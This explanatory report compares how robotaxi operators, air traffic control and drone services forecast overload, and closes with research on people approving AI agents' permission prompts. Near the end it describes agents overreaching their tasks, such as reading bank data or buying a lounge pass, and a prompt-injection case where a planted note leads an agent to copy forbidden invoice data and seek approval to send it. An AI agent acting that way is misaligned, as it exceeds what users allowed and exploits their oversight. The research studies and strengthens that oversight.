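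The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service was suspended, because cars without passengers still had to get off the street.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a competing explanation, that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. If that were the main cause, staffing would have made no difference. However, Waymo's filing does not mention a lost connection, and the company told the same March 2026 hearing that requests had overwhelmed its system. A local network failure may also have stranded some cars, but the backlog explanation is better supported.

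Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports this. Signals were dark from noon, so the company had up to five hours to cut the number of cars or the number of questions. It did start sending cars back at 3 p.m., but it did so because its own facilities had lost power.

Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals jump. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the context they lacked and reduces the number of requests. At the hearing, the company also promised a triage system for urgent problems and more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline.

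Marking a region is the most useful of these because it amounts to answering hundreds of cars at once. But Waymo introduced the confirmations as a safety check, and marking a region leaves more of the judgement to the software on a night when pedestrians and other drivers are behaving oddly. The 7,000 crossings are some reassurance, but Waymo does not say how many of them a person had confirmed.

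Waymo refused on 9 January to say how many cars had stalled, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. It released the figures three weeks later. At the hearing it still would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. The city supervisors doubted that the promised changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

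Their doubts had some basis. Waymo cars stalled again in the gridlock around the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, when a blackout marker was no help because the cause was a holiday crowd. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked California for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

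Wuhan was the largest market in China for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service run by the technology company Baidu. Police there began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). More than 100 had frozen at about the same time. Gioino writes in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026) that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure.

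Passengers had very different experiences of calling for help. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one passenger describes seeing a message on the car's screen promising staff within five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and said he could leave, so he opened the door and walked away. Another passenger told a reporter that the system cut him off each time he pressed the button and that he needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service. Rescue staff were still slow to arrive, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

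Phoenix attributes the stoppage to a failure in Baidu's cloud system, the remote computers with which the cars exchange data, but Baidu has not confirmed this. *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that neither the company nor the government had made the cause public, and FintecDaily found the same in September. Any account of the mechanism is therefore inferred from how the cars behaved.

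Baidu closed its Wuhan service the next day. In April, China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, which prevented every company from adding driverless cars, starting trials or entering new cities. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) reports that three government bodies told the cities involved to carry out a full safety review. The review ended in late June, and permits resumed gradually in July. By August people could hail Apollo Go cars again in some outlying districts of Wuhan, though FintecDaily describes users in one district waiting a long time without getting a car.

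### Why more staff would help in one city and hardly in the other

During the San Francisco outage, Waymo's cars still worked, but they were waiting for someone to confirm decisions that took seconds to check, and too few people were on duty to do so. Every extra person would have shortened the queue. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, drew that conclusion in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) and called for rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

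If the reports of a cloud failure in Wuhan are right, the cars could not have acted on remote advice, however many people were ready to give it. More phone staff would have helped calm and guide passengers stranded on elevated roads, but moving the cars required people on site. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that 20 field crews each need 25 minutes to reach and move a car. They would clear 100 cars in about two hours, and doubling the number of remote advisers would not shorten that time.

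In both cases, it matters what a car does when no answer comes. During the blackout, Waymo's cars waited at the junction. Aurora says its trucks pull off the road if nobody responds, and Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with staff. The blackout fit neither description, because by Waymo's account the connection still worked and the answers were only late. A time limit would cover this situation. For example, after a minute without an answer, the car would take the most cautious option that gets it out of the lane. Assessments that assume an operator always answers will not show that this rule is missing.

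Such a default has to run on the car alone, so that it still works when a server fails, and it has to move the car out of the traffic lane. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily described the Wuhan stoppage as a probable safety self-check, and compared it with Waymo's cars halting under a "minimal risk" strategy in San Francisco. A halted car is unlikely to hit anything, but it may create new risks for an ambulance behind it or a passenger on an expressway. On a gridlocked street there may be nowhere to pull over, which is a reason to act before the gridlock forms.

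That means taking cars off the road early, which engineers call shedding load. Zoox told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time, and that it will reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more people or move work to another centre when needed. In the invented blackout, seventy people can answer 140 requests a minute and the unaffected cars make 67, which leaves enough capacity for about 370 of the 1,000 cars in the dark city. The company would have to park more than 600 of them to stop the queue from growing, and more to bring waits back to a few seconds.

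Parking 600 cars takes time and perhaps some help from the same staff, so the signal to start should come from the cause of the surge, such as an outage on the power company's map, before requests pile up. Air traffic managers do something comparable when they forecast congestion and hold aircraft on the ground. Waymo's new alert is triggered by the requests themselves, so it can only fire once the surge has begun.

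San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises with the city to test them. Its agencies point out that the blackout was mild compared with an earthquake, when many more streets might be blocked and fire engines would have more fires to reach.

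## How traffic management predicts congestion and warns of conflicts

To decide when to hold aircraft on the ground, air traffic managers watch a flow, meaning the number of aircraft that will be in one place at one time, and leave the individual aircraft to controllers. The method has five steps:

1. Aircraft report their positions, and airlines file the routes they plan to fly.
2. Software projects each aircraft's path forward in time.
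3. The software compares the projection with a limit, which is either a number of aircraft in one place or a minimum distance between two of them.
4. If the projection breaks the limit, the software warns a person.
5. The person delays, reroutes or separates the aircraft.

Too many aircraft in one place is congestion. A predicted loss of the required distance between two aircraft is a conflict.

### Counting the aircraft in a sector

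Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors, each managed by one controller or a small team. If 60 flights an hour enter a sector and each takes 15 minutes to cross it, the sector holds an average of 60 × 0.25 = 15 aircraft. Call centres calculate their workload the same way, using handling time instead of crossing time.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, sets a limit for each sector that triggers an alert when predicted traffic exceeds it. The 2014 edition of its rules for control facilities, *Facility Operation and Administration*, based the limit on the average time aircraft took to cross the sector: 5 aircraft for 3 minutes, 10 for 6 minutes, 15 for 9 minutes, and 18 for 11 minutes or more. Up to the cap of 18, this works out to one new aircraft every 36 seconds. The example sector, with 15 aircraft, would have been within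 its limit of 18.

A limit based only on crossing time is the same for 15 aircraft on parallel courses as for 15 that are climbing and descending through one another's paths. Afshar (2016) notes criticism that the calculation was too simple, so some limits did not match the real point of overload. The FAA has since replaced the table. According to its *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters*, the new limits come from a model of controller workload that it developed with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Staff can also change a limit for storms, turbulence or broken navigation equipment. If they cut the example sector's limit from 18 to 12 because of a storm, the sector could take only 12 / 0.25 = 48 flights an hour, and managers would have to delay or reroute 12 of the 60.

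An average of 15 also hides the peaks. If flights entered the sector at random, it would hold more than 18 aircraft about 18% of the time. Real traffic is more even because controllers space it out, but the count still varies, so the FAA's software predicts it for every minute. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) describes these predictions and a rule under which one minute above the limit puts a whole 15-minute interval on alert.

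Traffic managers disliked this rule. Controllers can usually cope with a single busy minute, and because the forecast updates every minute, a change of one or two flights near the limit makes the alert flicker on and off. Gilbo and his co-authors proposed starting an alert only after three overloaded minutes close together and ending it after three normal minutes in a row. They tried this on a real forecast for a sector with a limit of 15. The existing rule flagged the whole of one busy hour, while the new one flagged 23 minutes of it, or 20 when it required five overloaded minutes. Short overloads never trigger the steadier alert, even when they are difficult to handle.

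The FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, the current rules, recommends looking 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead. The 2014 edition advised waiting to act until about an hour before the predicted overload, which left time to check the forecast again. It also advised acting mainly on overloads that would last more than about five minutes. Traffic management staff must tell the affected controllers about every red alert and recommend an action. They pass on a yellow alert only if their analysis shows that abnormal operations will hurt the sector's service.

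The rules also require facilities to log red alerts and keep the log for 45 days. The log must include any period when a facility suspended the alerts, so that a later reviewer can tell whether a period without alerts was quiet or the alerts were off. If the same sector keeps overloading, the facility has to study the cause and may redesign the sector. A robotaxi company could keep the same kind of record of the hours when its own alerts were off.

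### Predicting that two aircraft will come too close

Away from airports, controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose two aircraft at the same height are 80 nautical miles apart and flying straight at each other, each at 480 knots, or 480 nautical miles an hour. They close at 960 knots, so they break the 5-mile minimum after

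(80 − 5) / 960 hours ≈ 4.7 minutes.

They would meet 19 seconds after that.

Most pairs do not meet head-on. The software can treat one aircraft as standing still and give the other the difference between their velocities, then check how close the moving aircraft's line passes to the still one. If the line passes 8 miles away, there is no conflict, but 3 miles is a conflict unless the aircraft are at different heights. Each check is simple, but 15 aircraft make 105 pairs and 300 make 44,850, which is too many for a person to work through, so software does this step.

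An early warning makes the remedy small. If one of the two head-on aircraft turns and the other holds its course, the turn that just keeps them 5 miles apart is

angle = 2 × arcsin(5 / distance between them).

When the aircraft are 80 miles apart, the turn is 7 degrees, which passengers would hardly notice. At 20 miles, 75 seconds before they meet, it is 29 degrees, and at 10 miles it is 60. The real turns are larger because an airliner needs time to change direction.

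The FAA gives its controllers a conflict probe, a tool that looks for pairs of aircraft predicted to pass too close to each other. The FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* lists its inputs as flight plans, forecast winds, the performance of each aircraft type, and the tracks the aircraft are flying. According to the FAA glossary entry reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict*, the probe shows a red alert if it predicts that two aircraft will pass within 5 nautical miles of each other, and a yellow alert if the predicted distance is between 5 and about 12 nautical miles.

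The yellow band allows for error in the projection. If an aircraft flies 10 knots faster than forecast, it will be 3.3 miles from its predicted position after 20 minutes and 20 miles from it after two hours. Software can still predict two hours ahead roughly how many aircraft a sector will hold, because early and late arrivals often offset each other. It has little chance of predicting which two aircraft will pass within 5 miles of each other. Congestion forecasts can therefore reach much further ahead than conflict warnings.

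The probe can miss real conflicts and warn of false ones. CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness* describes a prototype, built by the European research project AISA, that checks other tools' warnings against a wider set of facts about the traffic. In simulations, it reacted to false outputs that the human controllers sometimes missed. However, the controllers disliked its recorded voice messages because they expected only pilots to talk to them.

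A conflict warning usually leaves the solution to the controller. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write that current tools identify conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do. The researchers, from Britain's air traffic service NATS and two research institutions, describe automated decisions as still distant after half a century of research.

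The same paper describes how NATS trains new controllers to give instructions that keep aircraft separated even if the controller says nothing more. For example, a controller who wants an aircraft to climb through another's path first clears it to a height 1,000 feet below the other. If the radio then fails, the aircraft levels off and both remain safe. Robotaxis that waited at dark junctions for a reply had no such instruction to fall back on.

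### Who acts, and how long they have

When a traffic forecast is wrong, several warnings can still alert controllers to a possible collision. The conflict probe predicts conflicts about 15 minutes ahead, according to Reyner (2026) in *FAA Eyes Palantir AI to Modernize Air Traffic Control*. If the controller has not resolved the conflict as it gets closer, a separate alarm goes off. AVweb's *Inside Conflict Alert* gives this alarm's range as 2.5 minutes en route and 40 seconds near airports. The difference came from computing power, because the en route computer covered far more aircraft and could take half a minute or more to check every pair.

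The last warning sounds in the cockpit without any involvement from the ground. According to FAA slides, it has two stages. The first alerts pilots to nearby traffic so that they can look for it and prepare, but they must not manoeuvre in response. The second tells them to climb or descend.

| Time ahead | Warning | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2.5 hours | Too many aircraft in a sector or at an airport | Traffic managers | Delay or reroute flights |
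| About 15 minutes | Two aircraft on course to come too close | Sector controller | Changes a height, heading or speed |
| 2.5 minutes, or 40 seconds near airports | The same, now close | Controller | Instructs the pilots at once |
| 20–48 seconds | Traffic nearby | Pilots | Look for the other aircraft |
| 15–35 seconds | Risk of collision | Pilots | Climb or descend as directed |

Further down the table, the people who act change from traffic managers to controllers to pilots because there is less time to pass messages. Traffic managers have time to telephone another facility, a controller with 40 seconds has time to give one instruction, and with 15 seconds left only the pilots can react.

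In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports that controllers saw warnings on their screens at least 20 seconds beforehand and tried to notify both aircraft. A correct warning can still come too late to help, because the controller has to notice it, work out what it means and speak, and then both crews have to hear, understand and respond.

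### Longer forecasts: airport gridlock and the FAA's SMART

Airports also jam on the ground. When a thunderstorm slows departures while arrivals keep landing, aircraft fill the taxiways until nothing can move, and other airports have to hold flights bound for the jammed one. MITRE built a tool that predicts taxi times up to two hours ahead, since long taxi times before take-off are often the first sign of gridlock. *Stopping Airport Gridlock in Its Tracks* (McCollum) describes a trial of the tool at the FAA's national command centre in the summer of 2022. Several times, its alerts led staff to call local facilities and plan a response, such as slowing arrivals so that departures could clear.

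The users thought most predictions matched other tools and later events. That is encouraging, but the account comes from MITRE itself and gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate. The tool was still in testing when McCollum wrote.

The FAA's larger project is SMART, software that uses AI to forecast traffic across the whole country. Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence competed to build it, and Air Space Intelligence won the contract in June 2026. In May, the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, said that all three companies had produced models of the airspace that matched reality "at about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the models predicted and how far ahead.

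AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said a controller would be able to separate two aircraft "an hour and a half, two hours before the conflict even happens". If he meant two particular aircraft passing within 5 miles of each other, that would be very hard, because position errors grow so fast. The FAA's announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), mostly uses "conflict" more loosely. In it, Bedford describes thousands of daily "scheduling conflicts" that end up as delays. These are closer to congestion, and software can plausibly forecast them hours ahead.

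SMART went live around Washington on 21 September 2026, and on 10 November the FAA announced its expansion to all 22 US en route control centres. FAA specialists in Washington review each suggestion and forward it to the command centre. The command centre sends it to the local facility, where managers decide whether to use it. The airline can also decline a new route. Controllers still keep the aircraft apart, and FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* says the tool is meant to reduce delays, not to improve safety.

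AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that by 10 November the software had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, too few to show how well the forecasts work in a bad storm. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) reports, citing Delta Air Lines, that facilities around Atlanta accepted 50 of 58 suggestions. Local staff evidently found most of them reasonable, but the figure doesn't include congestion that the software failed to predict.

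In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA announced the national expansion 50 days after launch, without addressing their questions on testing and training. The controllers' union says it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART.

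### Drone traffic without a controller for every aircraft

Drone traffic services use the same chain of positions, plans, projections and limits as air traffic control. But a meal delivery doesn't earn enough to pay for a controller's time, so software also makes the decisions in ordinary cases.

U-space is the European Union's name for airspace with shared digital services for drones. A 2021 regulation sets out four basic services, which identify who is flying where, show operators which areas are closed, authorise flight plans, and share information about nearby traffic. A provider authorises a flight only if its plan does not overlap in space and time with plans already authorised, and among ordinary flights the earlier request has priority.

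Suppose one drone has reserved a corridor above a river from 10:00 to 10:06, and a second operator requests the same corridor from 10:04. The software rejects the request, and the operator asks for 10:06 or another height instead. The system has removed the conflict before take-off by giving each drone its own block of space and time, without anyone watching either drone.

The American rules are less settled. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight. It would replace case-by-case exemptions with general standards for both the flights and the companies that provide traffic services to them, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026). Drones would have to identify themselves remotely and be able to detect and avoid other aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108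 Rule* reports that the rule was still not final in early December 2026, with a legal deadline of 7 December. In July an official said the final text would be very close to what was already public, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

These services can only separate flights whose plans or positions they receive. A small private aeroplane or a helicopter may fly low without broadcasting its position, leaving the software no plan or track to compare. To deal with this, the American proposal would change the right-of-way rules so that drones generally have priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast, except around take-off and landing, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas.

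AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the first-round comments concerned this change. An obvious objection is that a pilot cannot reliably give way to a small drone that is hard to spot. The rule works better as pressure on pilots to carry a transmitter, which would make their aircraft visible to the software. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

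### Robotaxis that block one another

Robotaxis already share more data with their operator than most aircraft share with a controller. The company knows where every car is and where it is going, but it is less clear whether it uses this data to manage the cars as a flow. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society after the San Francisco blackout, Smith points to pictures of Waymo cars blocking other Waymo cars. He argues that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which may be difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

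Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, offers this as speculation and does not claim that it caused the jams, but the mechanism is sound. Four cars around a city block could each be waiting for the one ahead to clear the next junction. If each car requests help from a different remote worker, all four workers could correctly reply that the car may go when the way is clear, and no car would move. Someone who sees all four would send one down a side street, and the other three could then move.

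The sector calculation also works for streets. If 120 robotaxis an hour enter a district and each spends 10 minutes there, the district holds 20 at a time. If the traffic lights go out and each car takes 20 minutes instead, the district holds 40 at the same rate of entry. A company with a limit of 30 could start turning cars away as soon as crossing times began to rise.

### What the method needs

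Forecasting a flow works for aircraft because air traffic meets six conditions, and most other fleets meet only some of them.

The software needs to know where each aircraft is, and a false position leads to a false forecast. FedScoop reports that an audit found gaps in how the FAA handles threats such as jamming, which drowns out a radio signal, and spoofing, which imitates one.

Units also have to declare their plans and follow them closely enough for the projection to be accurate. Airlines file routes before departure, and a robotaxi has a destination. A coding agent works out its steps as it goes, so it can declare less in advance.

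Without an upper bound on aircraft speed, the software would have to treat every pair of aircraft as a possible conflict at every moment. If no airliner flies faster than 480 knots over the ground, two of them can close at most 320 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so the software can ignore every pair more than 325 nautical miles apart.

Common rules let the software use the same test for every operator. The 5-mile minimum applies to every airline in the sector, and a shared order of priority determines which of two drones gets the corridor.

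Someone must have the authority to change a plan, and the units must obey. Pilots have to follow a controller's instructions except in an emergency, but San Francisco could only message the robotaxi companies to ask them to keep their cars away from a fire.

Finally, there has to be enough time to act between the forecast and the harm, and a safe action to take. On the day SMART went live, a construction crew in New Jersey cut a fibre line, and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast. Aircraft that had not yet taken off could wait safely at the gate.

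## What people miss when they answer warnings and approval requests

A correct warning can reach the right person in time and still fail because that person has seen hundreds like it that meant nothing. An AI agent's permission prompts can fail in the same way. The problem starts with the number of meaningless warnings and prompts, before anyone gets tired or careless.

### Most warnings about rare events are false

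Suppose a company's AI agents take 100,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are dangerous. An automatic check catches 90% of the dangerous actions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. In a day it flags

dangerous actions: 10 × 0.9 = 9

harmless actions: 99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 500

Only 1 in 57 of the 509 warnings is real. Someone who dismissed them all without reading them would be right 98% of the time but would let every dangerous action through.

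The cause is the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous, which here is 1 in 10,000. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of dangerous actions that the check catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of warnings that are real = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

If 1 action in 100 were dangerous, the same check would be right nearly two times in three.

Catching more of the dangerous actions would barely change the proportion of false alarms. A check that missed nothing would still raise 500 false alarms a day for 10 real ones. Reducing false alarms would help a lot, but it usually means missing more dangerous actions. Suppose a check gives each action a danger score and flags everything above a threshold, and the scores of harmless and dangerous actions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls tenfold,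 to 0.05%, would cut the share of dangerous actions caught from 90% to about 71%. The supervisor would get 50 false alarms a day for 7 real ones, which is far easier to work with, but three dangerous actions a day would pass unflagged instead of one.

Reading the original 509 warnings at half a minute each would take more than four hours, and hardly anyone stays equally alert for that long.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

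During the Second World War, well-trained, motivated British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they kept watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a dial in steps and report the occasional double step. According to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same decline, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

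Psychologists disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. People might become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they might need stronger evidence before they report one. Participants in laboratory studies after the war often began to need stronger evidence, perhaps because they had worked out how rare the signals were. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, adds that some people may stop looking, and that the usual measurements can hardly distinguish this from the other two explanations.

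People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rarer and when harmless events come faster. If the same holds for software engineers, an agent that asks permission for every trivial command makes a dangerous one harder to notice.

The evidence is mixed on whether people get worse over time when they watch several things at once. In one well-known experiment, people watching three displays declined from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout. A supervisor of many units could therefore perform badly without getting worse over time.

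Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on results reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to pay attention did nothing. People who practise with frequent signals also do better later, when signals are rare. These results support planting mock dangerous requests among the real ones and telling supervisors whether they caught them. If 1 request in 100 were a mock, supervisors would see apparently dangerous requests about a hundred times as often as in the example above, and their employer would learn their miss rate.

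### Relying on the automation

Supervisors often have software monitoring alongside them, and it changes what they look at. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* describes an early experiment in which forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions. For some people the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, and for others the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes. People were much worse at noticing the routine's failures when its reliability stayed constant. A steady record seems to stop people from checking, which is a problem for designers because they would not want to make a safety check erratic on purpose.

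A related effect, automation bias, is the tendency to rely on an automatic aid's output instead of one's own observation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues with 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid, and their response rate was much lower than that of the students who relied on the flight instruments alone.

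*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared the same events with and without an aid and found that having the aid caused people to overlook events. When the aid made no error, however, people who had it did modestly better than people who didn't. Whether an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how bad those failures are. In the Coventry experiment, relying on the cars' messages worked because the messages were usually right.

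Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents make over-reliance worse because the person who is supposed to check the agent also wants the task finished. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, which is that the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. They recommend that developers add deliberate friction at important moments, and that employers rotate supervisors and train them to recognise fatigue. Much of their evidence comes from older automation or from people who use chatbots to write, so the claim that supervising agents weakens people's ability to supervise them is plausible but has not been tested much.

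### Alarm floods

Chemical plants and refineries have had to decide how many alarms one operator can handle. ISA-18.2, the alarm standard of the International Society of Automation, treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable for one operator and about 300 as the most one can manage. It counts ten or more in 10 minutes as a flood. By that standard, the 509 daily warnings in the invented example are too many for one person, even if they are spread evenly through the day.

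Warnings and approval requests rarely arrive at an even rate. When a pump fails, pressure, temperature and flow all leave their normal range, and each sets off its own alarms. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, one every two or three seconds. The surge of requests during the San Francisco blackout likewise came from a single event. The plant operators had the harder job in one respect, because one of the alarms explained the rest and they had no time to read them all. The process industry's main remedy is to keep anything that needs no action from the operator out of the alarm system.

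### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic, the AI company behind the coding agent Claude Code, tested how well people catch a dangerous request from an agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about.

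They stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

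If the testers had checked the commands that the reviewer allowed, the two together would have caught 937 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. If people and the reviewer had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have stopped 13.6% of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, or about 16. They stopped 6, so the commands that got past the reviewer were probably also the ones that looked most innocent to a person. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same if the reviewer screened commands first. They might do better with fewer prompts to answer, or worse if they trusted the reviewer.

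The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who clicked through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. Still, the drop is in the direction that vigilance research would predict. The drop also matters for fan-out. If each agent sends a prompt every two minutes, someone supervising one agent reaches the fiftieth prompt after 100 minutes, and someone supervising four reaches it after 25.

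With over a thousand testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two points either way. The setting is a bigger concern, because the testers worked in unfamiliar code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Developers might be quicker to notice a command that wipes their own database, though they might not if they were absorbed in a deadline.

Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the result to justify making the reviewer the default. It does not say how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for these problems to explain fully, but the exact numbers are not reliable estimates for other tools or workplaces.

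### When danger is common

An independent experiment found that people were much better at refusing. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited Americans from outside the software industry and had them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the task required, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

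Base rates would predict the difference from the testers' 13.6%, since 7 of 18 requests were out of bounds instead of one in a long session. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, the whole session took about 11 minutes, and the actions were milder. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant telephone the airport, though nobody had asked for a call, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

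Yan also tried to reduce the number of prompts by having another group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only about 40% of the out-of-bounds actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions they should have refused, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every request by hand. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful, perhaps because they assumed that a request which got past their own rules must be reasonable. People in all the groups said they felt in control.

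### Does approving 97% of requests mean that nobody reads them?

We can't tell from an approval rate alone whether people are reading the requests, because most requests may be harmless and deserve approval. In the invented example, a perfect judge would approve 99.99% of the actions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click by reflex, but it also accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

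Better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers know which requests are dangerous. The testers approved 86% of the planted commands, and the harmlessness of the other prompts cannot explain that. The approval rate from daily use covers more decisions, but it would not be enough evidence on its own.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of single requests, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But a plan offers more to disagree with, and a user may reject one because it would produce an ugly design or because they have changed their mind. The higher rejection rate therefore doesn't show that users would spot a dangerous step in a plan. Users also can't learn much from an approved plan about what the agent will do when a step fails and it has to improvise.

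A history of approvals is also a poor record of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a survey of 115 more. How closely people checked a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time they had and what could go wrong. The paper concludes that tools should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. If a tool offers to stop asking after the tenth approval, for example, it may be making a permanent rule based on fatigue.

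### What the prompt shows

The rarity of dangerous requests cannot be the only problem, since people also approve them when they make up half of all requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, six of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed and the prompt looks routine, but the request is forbidden because of what the agent copied into the file several steps earlier.

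Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

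People who had more information clearly made fewer bad approvals. It is uncertain whether adding the one-sentence summary to the log helps, because with 20 people per group the data fit anything from a large benefit to a small harm. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance.

Better prompts take more time. The fullest version took 17 seconds longer than the short description, which adds up to about 28 minutes over 100 prompts. The extra time seems worthwhile for a few consequential actions but hard to justify for every action, especially when most are harmless.

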